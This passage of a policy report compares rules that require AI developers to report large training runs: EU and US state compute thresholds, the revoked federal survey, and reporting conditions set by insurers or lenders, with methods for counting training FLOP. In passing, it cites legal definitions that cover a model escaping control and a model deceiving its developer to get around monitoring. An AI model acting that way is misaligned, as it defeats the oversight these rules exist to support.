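# Choosing signals for reporting frontier AI training runs: compute thresholds and financial disclosure

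## What a reporting rule for training runs has to do

A reporting rule for AI training runs is a law, regulation or contract term that requires a company to report information about the very large computations it uses to train AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such rules since 2024. Each rule uses a measurement to determine which companies and models it covers, because no authority could read a report on every model. The measurement is a proxy for whether a model will be able to do serious harm, which nobody can observe in advance. The three American states describe that harm in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a chemical,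 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or grave crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

### How a training run works

An AI model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) in a fixed arrangement (its architecture), and training changes the numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the model has a general command of language and a great deal of knowledge. Later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, makes it useful. In fine-tuning, the developer continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks,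 a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software shifts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A developer can also continue training an earlier model, which makes it harder to say when a run began.

Anyone writing a rule has to consider how much computation the stages after pretraining use. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning takes about 1% as much computation as pretraining, or about 14% at the high end, and recommended counting pretraining alone. Those figures are out of date because they predate models trained to reason through long problems, which take far more reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also reported that improvements after pretraining could add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A report on pretraining alone would describe an unfinished model, and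 all three state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count.

The unit of that count is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total over the whole run. People regularly confuse it with speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington research institute CSIS, contains this confusion. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the number in the state laws, would take some 530,000 of those chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running for a year.

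In general:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

Computation, hardware and spending rise together because chips and running time both cost money. If a developer rents A100s at an assumed price of $1 an hour and gets 40% of their top speed out of them, 10^26 FLOP takes about 220 million chip-hours and costs about $220 million. Ten times the computation costs about ten times as much. This proportion holds between projects that pay similar prices for similar chips, but the cost of a given number of FLOP falls over the years because newer chips deliver more operations per dollar.

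### Trigger, report and restriction

People debating these rules in public tend to conflate three decisions: what triggers the duty to report, what the developer must then disclose, and whether anyone may stop or limit the project.

European Union law separates the trigger for reporting, the report itself and the power to restrict a model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the law presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and, under the official text of the Commission's *Article 52*, include information demonstrating that the model meets the condition. Passing the threshold does not itself remove a model from the market, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as Stan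 (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Under California's SB 53, the amount of compute used in training, measured in FLOP, triggers the reporting requirement, but the developer never has to report that amount. According to the copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the basic report on a new model contains the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general conditions on use. The report does not have to include the date training began either.

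A trigger for reporting can be less accurate than a trigger for restrictions. Training compute is a crude guide to danger, which is a serious objection to banning all models above 10^26 FLOP but a much weaker one to requiring their developers to file a report. Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction. They defend compute thresholds as a first filter that helps an authority decide where to look, and argue that the choice of safety measures should generally rest on closer study of the model. They would also allow precautionary measures at the threshold, provided that the authority can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

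### Four tests for a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what a threshold is for before setting its value. If the purpose is to find out about training runs, four properties of a trigger matter most. SB 53 comes close to listing three of them. It directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the act's definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

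A reporting rule has to give warning before or during training. An authority that learns of a run at the start can ask how the developer will protect the parameters from theft and what tests it has planned, whereas one that learns at release can only react. Computation works well as an early signal because developers have to plan ahead to assemble thousands of chips. EU lawmakers gave this reason in the preamble to the AI Act, which notes that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources up front (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The number of users can't give early warning because a model has no users while it is being trained.

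A reporting rule should track what a model can do, and training compute does this loosely. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that link more training compute to lower prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. But better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, and two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

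**Can an outsider check it?** A company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computation a customer used, and Heim and Koessler argue that the company could confirm the amount without revealing how the customer's model works. Outsiders without this information can only estimate. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so the true counts may well be higher.

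Any reporting cutoff will miss some projects that an authority would want to hear about and catch others needlessly, and moving the cutoff trades one error for the other. Suppose that developers start 40 sizeable projects in a year and the authority would want to hear about 10 of them. A high cutoff catches 8 projects, including 7 of the 10, so it misses 3 and catches 1 needlessly. A lower cutoff catches 22, including 9 of the 10, so it misses 1 and catches 13 needlessly. The lower cutoff therefore finds two more of the projects that matter, but it also catches twelve more that don't. Which cutoff is better depends on what the rule requires developers to do. If they must file a notice that costs $50,000 to prepare, the twelve extra cases cost $600,000 in total, which looks cheap. If they must complete a full programme of testing and audits at $5 million per project, those cases cost $60 million.

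No single measurement does best on all four. Direct tests of a model's abilities track ability better than any count of FLOP, but they need a model to test, and they are slow and open to dispute. Heim and Koessler prefer computation for the first filter mainly because it can be measured earlier and more easily. Their argument is weaker where computation is less closely linked to ability.

### The rules in force or enacted in December 2026

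The governing texts are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Rule | Trigger | What it sets off | Added duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | None (no revenue tier) | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
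| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Model report by release; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; risk findings in the model report; regular summaries of risk from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Model report by release; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a company disclosure statement every two years | January 2027 |
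| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Model report by release; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a yearly company disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

The EU's 10^25 figure creates a presumption of systemic risk, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the figure. Both provisions allow judgement to correct a crude trigger. The state laws give no official a comparable power to add a single model. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties on other kinds of AI system, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

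The state laws define revenue as the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Lawmakers added the revenue test to spare smaller companies the heavier duties, but the laws still cover those companies. SB 53 requires any developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish a model report and report incidents, whatever its revenue. This contradicts CSIS's description of the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

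The main extra duty is to publish a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and responds to incidents. The framework covers the company's frontier models generally and need not mention any training run in progress. The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, or if the harm is large enough to count as a catastrophe. The only incident that counts without prior harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

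None of this gives notice that a run is starting. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue begins pretraining a 10^26-FLOP model on 1 February 2027, moves to reinforcement learning in June, lets its staff use the model from September and releases it in November. Its safety framework is already on its website, as California and New York require, but on 1 February it does not have to tell any of the three states about the new run. State officials may see the first sign of it in the autumn, in a confidential summary of risks from internal use, and the public learns of the model from the report in November. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe and knows from the outset that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the European Commission by about the middle of February. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that this duty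 can arise before training is complete. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 imposed a similar federal duty, covering both planned and current runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it.

SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run, which is a little odd because the act counts as a frontier developer anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP. A company can therefore acquire that legal status on the first day of a run. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. This looks closer to advance notice, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and a developer that has filed one can start further runs without filing again unless those details change. New York could go further without a new statute,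 because the RAISE Act lets the responsible office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The act's examples concern incidents and safety frameworks, but the wording looks broad enough to include notice of a run.

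## Deciding who sets the rule: regulator, insurer or lender

In New York, a public office has the power to add reporting requirements, but private companies can also demand information from a developer. An insurer can ask about training runs before it sells a policy, and a lender can require reporting in a loan contract. Brokers and insurers already discuss insurance as a way to police AI, so anyone designing a reporting rule has to decide whether it needs to come from the state.

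Five questions help decide whether a regulator, insurer or lender should set the rule. Can it compel developers to answer? Does it learn of training runs early? Does it lose money when a model harms outsiders (people who have no contract with the developer)? Do its rules cover every developer? Is it allowed to share what it learns?

| | Regulator | Insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compels an answer | Yes, if a statute gives it the power | Only from companies that want cover | Only from companies that borrow |
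| Hears early | Yes, if the rule covers planned runs | At application and yearly renewal, or sooner if the policy requires notice | Before it lends, then on the dates in the contract |
| Loses money when outsiders are harmed | No | Yes, up to the policy limit | Only if the harm stops the borrower repaying |
| Reaches every developer | Everyone within its jurisdiction | No, unless the law makes insurance compulsory | No |
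| May pass on what it learns | As far as the statute allows | As far as the contract allows, unless a law requires more | As for an insurer |

### What the United States tried

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that threaten national security, the economy or public health. Until the Secretary chose other technical conditions, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

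A company had to report its ongoing and planned training, the protections around that training, who held the trained model's parameters and how they were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a list of clusters would have been close to a list of everyone able to finish a reportable run within a month. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large runs by foreign customers. Reports from cluster owners and cloud companies would have given the government some evidence of runs that developers did not report.

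Commerce acted under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand reports, issue subpoenas, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reports to follow the survey. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the Bureau every 15 January, April, July and October to list any run above 10^26 operations, or any very large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that had reported once would have to keep confirming, for seven further quarters, that it had nothing new to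 report, so a missed report would have been easy to notice.

The company in the earlier example starts a run on 1 February 2027. If it had settled its plans by 15 October 2026, its notice on that date would have told the Bureau about the run three and a half months ahead. If it had decided in late January to start at once, the Bureau would not have learned of the run until 15 April, ten weeks into training. A fixed calendar works well for projects that take months to arrange. It handles sudden decisions badly, but these are rare when a project needs ten thousand chips.

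The burden on companies looks small. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. However, the information would have stayed inside the government, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing or disclosing it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence.

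The scheme's weak point was its legal basis. The Bureau had to justify a safety questionnaire by the needs of arms manufacturers. It argued that the defence industry would soon build these models into its products and that the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure. More importantly, the scheme depended on one president's order. The proposed rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The quarterly reports never began. The power to run such surveys comes from the statute, so a later president could use it again as long as Congress keeps the statute in force.

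Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on developers to volunteer. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government therefore cannot compel developers to take part, and its tests can begin only when most of the training is over.

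### The European duty to notify

European lawmakers put their reporting duty into legislation, which no single official can revoke. Under the text published by the European Commission, a developer has two weeks to give notice once its model passes 10^25 FLOP or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition extends the duty into the planning phase, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* points out. A company that reserved chips in October for a run of 10^26 FLOP can hardly argue that it learned only in February that it would pass 10^25, so its notice could fall due before the run starts.

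A developer may contest the classification, but if the Commission rejects its arguments, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a developer doesn't report a model that meets the threshold and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the developer. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the computational resources and energy they used, and hand it over on request, so officials can check a notice against it.

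The EU is also more open than Commerce would have been. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, though the public learns less from a list of names than it would from the notices themselves.

The harder problem is that the duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. The Commission interprets this to include some internal uses, such as processes essential for providing a service to others. But an American company that trains a model, keeps it out of Europe and uses it only for its own research would still appear to fall outside the rules. Several of the incidents that a regulator would most want to prevent, such as theft of the parameters, can happen to such a model.

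### How an insurance policy could require a report

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. Before selling a policy, the insurer's underwriter questions the company, decides whether to insure it, and sets the price, the exclusions (losses the insurer will not cover) and the limit (the most the insurer will pay). Each step could produce information about training runs.

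The simplest method is to ask on the application form whether the company plans to start a run above 10^26 FLOP during the policy year. Underwriters already ask for test results and model cards (developers' short descriptions of their models), as David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, discusses in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). If the policy incorporates the answers, they can become warranties, and the insurer can refuse a claim if one is false. A developer that answered "no" in January and began such a run in March without telling anyone might have no cover. Because plans can genuinely change during the year, the insurer would add a clause requiring the developer to give notice if they do.

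Some AI policies already come close to this. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, used for its declared purpose. A new model is uninsured until the company declares it, so these policies in effect create a reporting duty without a statute. But the company has no pressing reason to declare a model before customers use it, because few people could sue before then. To get notice when training starts, an insurer would have to cover what can go wrong during training, such as theft of the parameters or an escape from a test environment, and make notice a condition of that cover.

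Insurers can also tie the coverage limit to reporting, for example by offering $20 million of cover to a developer that reports nothing and $200 million to one that reports every run. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues that insurers should offer full cover only to clients with a sound system for managing AI risk. Under all of these arrangements, a developer that doesn't report loses insurance, so its incentive to report depends on how much insurance it could otherwise buy.

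### What insurers have done about AI

So far insurers have put more effort into excluding AI from coverage than into asking about it. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced what it called an absolute exclusion for policies covering directors and officers, professional services and the managers of benefit plans. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, failure to recognise AI content from someone else, the insured company's AI policies, and breaches of legal duties concerning AI.

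Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard forms that much of the American industry uses, followed in 2026 with three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) from general liability policies. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work. State lawmakers had those two harms in mind when they defined a catastrophe.

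By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. Filing a form with a state only gives an insurer the option of using it, and in July 2026 a Verisk vice president who had helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that AIG and Chubb also have the option, and that AIG said it takes on the standard forms automatically. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and warned that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere.

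An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no further reason to ask about AI, which makes it less likely to collect reports. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them, so in most cases the insurer carries the risk without having priced it. Only a policy that expressly covers AI gives the underwriter a reason to study the developer. Underwriters of such policies often run simulations to see how often a model makes errors, which the Wall Street Journal story calls a de facto audit.

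These policies are small. Munich Re, a company that mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), but one person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

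Anthropic made the same point to investors in its registration statement. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, even though copyright disputes are an ordinary liability for an AI company.

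### The gap between the harm and the insurer's loss

Insurers appeal to policy thinkers because they pay when things go wrong, though only up to the policy limit. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with a $1 billion limit has an expected payout of $1 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

Once the harm exceeds the limit,

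insurer's share = policy limit ÷ total harm

and the probability drops out. This is worth noticing, because people often hope that better risk models will sharpen insurers' incentives. A better model may change the insurer's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but its share of the harm stays at 1%. With the limits available today the share is smaller still: 0.3% for a $300 million policy and 0.05% for Munich Re's $50 million.

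Now suppose that extra testing would halve the chance of disaster. It would save society an expected $50 million a year and the insurer $500,000, which is the largest discount the insurer could justify. If the tests cost $5 million, that discount alone won't persuade a developer to run them. But if victims could also collect $30 billion from the developer's own assets, the tests would save the developer an expected $15 million, and it should run them without being asked. If the tests cost $20 million, the developer and insurer would together save only $15.5 million and would skip them, although society would gain a net $30 million.

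The gap disappears for smaller harms. A 1 in 100 annual chance of $500 million in damage has an expected cost to the same insurer of the full $5 million a year, so it has a strong incentive to assess the risk carefully. Unfortunately, the state laws' definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion for property damage, and an insurer with a $1 billion limit has no such incentive to consider how far the damage might exceed that amount.

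### Boilers and reactors

Insurers have enforced safety standards for dangerous machines before. In April 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded, killing more than a thousand people. The following year a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut. It sold boiler owners insurance against explosions, along with regular inspections by an engineer. Owners who ignored the engineer could lose their policies. Because an inspection cost far less than an explosion, the company could spend heavily on inspections. Many American states later accepted them in place of their own.

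Boilers suited this arrangement unusually well because they stayed in one place, an engineer could see the corrosion, explosions were common enough for the company to learn what caused them, and a policy could cover most of the damage from a typical explosion. None of this holds for a frontier model. Voluntary insurance also left out owners who didn't buy it. Massachusetts set up a board to write compulsory boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

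Nuclear power is a closer match, since accidents are very rare and potentially enormous. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on it to propose a scheme for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic AI incidents and some near misses, whether or not they were at fault. Their liability would be capped, and it would be exclusive, meaning victims could not sue anyone else in the supply chain. Developers would have to carry insurance for it.

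Trout argues that a legal cap on liability, though it seems to favour the industry, makes more money available to victims if it is set well above the company's own resources and backed by compulsory insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, and without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. The United States has capped liability for radiological damage since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act sets the cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry. European countries add public money to private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is 1.5% of the €100 billion that a disaster on the scale of the earlier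 example would cost.

Nuclear insurers' methods are more relevant to reporting. They had almost no accident statistics, so they modelled the causes of accidents and sent specialised engineers to inspect plants regularly. No single company could bear the risk, so they pooled their capacity in American Nuclear Insurers, which shared its inspection findings and recommendations with the operators. The operators set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

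Trout presents this as a success for private oversight, and it was, but the institute succeeded partly by going to a public regulator. The insurers also never had to find out who was running a reactor. Operating one requires a federal licence, so a list of operators existed before inspections began. A reporting rule for training runs is meant to create the equivalent list. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using insurers as a second check once a public authority has found the projects, but it is much less useful for working out how to find them.

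### Reporting as a condition of a loan

A lender can set a reporting rule through a covenant, a promise in a loan contract that binds the borrower until it repays the loan. A covenant could require a developer to tell the lender 30 days before starting any run above 10^26 FLOP, and to confirm the final training compute a month after the run ends. If the developer broke the promise, the lender could demand immediate repayment. More often, it would use that threat to get a fee, a higher interest rate or better information.

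One advantage of relying on lenders is that they could learn about a large run before any regulator is notified. A developer that wants to borrow $3 billion for chips has to explain what the chips are for before it gets the money.

A reporting duty set by a lender applies only to developers that have a loan, and developers can raise money by selling shares instead. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), and Anthropic turned to the stock market in 2026. Google pays for its models from the profits of its other businesses. A research division with a rich parent may never sign a loan contract, and a parent that borrows can usually do so on the strength of its whole business, without discussing particular projects. A developer that does have a loan can end the covenant by repaying early.

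A loan covenant can also bind the wrong company. Often a data centre company borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them to the developer. The covenant then binds the data centre company, which may know how many chips the developer uses but nothing about what it is training.

Lenders have little reason to push for safety. Suppose a bank lends $2 billion against chips that it could resell for $1 billion. If the $100 billion disaster bankrupts the developer, the bank loses $1 billion. Its expected loss is therefore $1 million a year, which is 1% of the expected damage, the same share as the insurer's. It can cover that by adding 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate. A lender prices the risk that it won't be repaid, and it loses nothing from an accident that leaves the borrower solvent. Borrowers also shop around, so a bank that asks more questions than its competitors tends to lose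 the business.

### The case for private rule-makers

The best argument for letting insurers set the rule starts from the weaknesses of government. Agencies have few experts and small budgets, and an official who overlooks a dangerous run does not pay for the damage. The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers act as private regulators out of self-interest, because safer clients let them charge lower premiums and attract more customers, and once a policy is in force, each avoided accident saves them money. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and track how their customers drive. An insurer can also rewrite its questions at the next renewal, while a legislature may take years to amend a definition. Trout adds that the developers that push ahead fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a vague future cost into a bill due this year,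 calculated by an insurer that does not share the developer's optimism.

Insurers could develop expertise that developers lack, since an underwriter who has examined five developers knows things that no single developer knows. But in 2026 insurers still had little of this expertise. Anthropic doubted that they had it, and no insurer had paid enough catastrophic AI claims to have learned from them.

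Speed is not a strong reason to prefer insurers to regulators. Commerce issued its mandatory survey in 88 days, and most companies renew their insurance policies only once a year. Politics ended the American scheme. A change of president would not end a rule set by insurers, but insurers can stop covering AI just as abruptly, and the exclusions of 2025 and 2026 show them preparing to do so.

Having money at risk makes an insurer attentive, but also gives it a reason to use what it learns against the client. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny cover to a company's directors over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Sacks offered this as a way to help enforce a voluntary industry agreement. It could easily have the opposite effect, because a company whose insurance depends on the absence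 of written warnings will discourage people from writing them. Regulators can reduce the fear of reporting by promising that a prompt report will not itself bring a penalty. An insurer can make the same promise, but only by giving up a ground for refusing claims.

Compulsory insurance answers some of these objections. If every large developer has to buy a policy, none can avoid an underwriter's questions by going uninsured. Trout also expects a mandate to solve the problem of competition among insurers. They would have to pool their capacity to cover such large risks, as they did for nuclear reactors, so a developer could not switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions. The pool could also pay for safety research that would otherwise benefit an insurer's competitors. The argument is persuasive for the market it describes, but lawmakers would have to create that market. Trout has since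 joined the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup. The paper says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

A mandate also narrows the gap between the harm and the insurer's loss, but insurers don't currently have the capacity to close it. Compulsory cover of $15 billion would raise the insurers' expected payout in the example to $15 million, or 15% of the expected harm. Trout proposes that the government reinsure or indemnify the risks that the market cannot cover, and the Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop. If the government covered everything above $15 billion, taxpayers would bear an expected loss of $85 million a year. The government would then need the answers to the underwriters' questions more than the underwriters would, because it would be the project's largest insurer.

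It could get them by making reports a condition of the backstop. The United States already collects information through insurers in another field where disasters are rare. Its terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002, makes a yearly data call that combines underwriting with a kind of war game. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting this call to AI. A statute could also override the private contracts that normally keep insurers' files confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a smaller step that needs no backstop: governments should decide insurers' pending requests for exclusions, and buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit cover for AI risks. Insurers would then have a reason to question every developer that wants government business, and outside auditors could check the answers.

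Insurer and lender requirements work better alongside a public reporting duty than in place of one. Insurers and lenders will never hear about a developer that has no insurance and no debt, but a regulator can still require it to report. Compulsory insurance also needs a public rule, because the statute has to specify which developers must buy a policy, and lawmakers need a metric and a threshold to do that.

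## Setting a compute cutoff and counting towards it

The EU and the three American states all chose training compute as their metric. The arithmetic for checking whether a project has passed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is easy, but people disagree about which computation to include in the total, and that choice can determine whether a developer has to report the project.

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, the software performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

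training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. If this model had a trillion parameters and used 200 billion for each token, counting the full trillion would overstate its training compute fivefold.

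The other method starts from the hardware, as in the earlier calculation for A100 chips. Ten thousand chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in six million seconds, or about 69 days.

A developer can use the design method once it has roughly settled the model's size and the amount of data. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) estimate that this happens one to three months before training. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, was written by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. The developer can also use the hardware method before training, but it has to guess how much of the chips' top speed it will achieve. After training, it can get the real figure from its logs.

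Outsiders usually have to rely on the hardware method, because developers guard the details of their models and datasets more closely than the size of their clusters. Training runs for language models typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the chips' top speed. An outsider who knew only that 10,000 of these chips had run for 69 days would put the total between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That range is precise enough to show that the run passed 10^25 and stayed well below 10^26.

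With full information, both methods are accurate enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the design formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, and about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier research that had to guess some of the inputs found gaps of up to a factor of two. A developer can easily make an error that large by using a chip's top speed for a number format it didn't train in, because that speed roughly doubles when the chip works with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

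A factor of 1.4 matters only to developers near the cutoff. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace it grows by a factor of 1.4 in less than three months.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both results and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official total. Results of 2.0 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 would give about 2.4 × 10^25. In the study's annex, they name the harmonic mean instead, which would change the total in this example by less than 2%.

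The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are looser, allowing developers to use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would therefore be acceptable even if the true total were 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's cutoff of 10^25. A developer whose estimate is below the cutoff must keep monitoring its compute usage and notify the Commission if it finds that the total will pass the cutoff.

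### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's (2025) broad principle is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Under California's SB 53, according to AGORA's copy, the total includes computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

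| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
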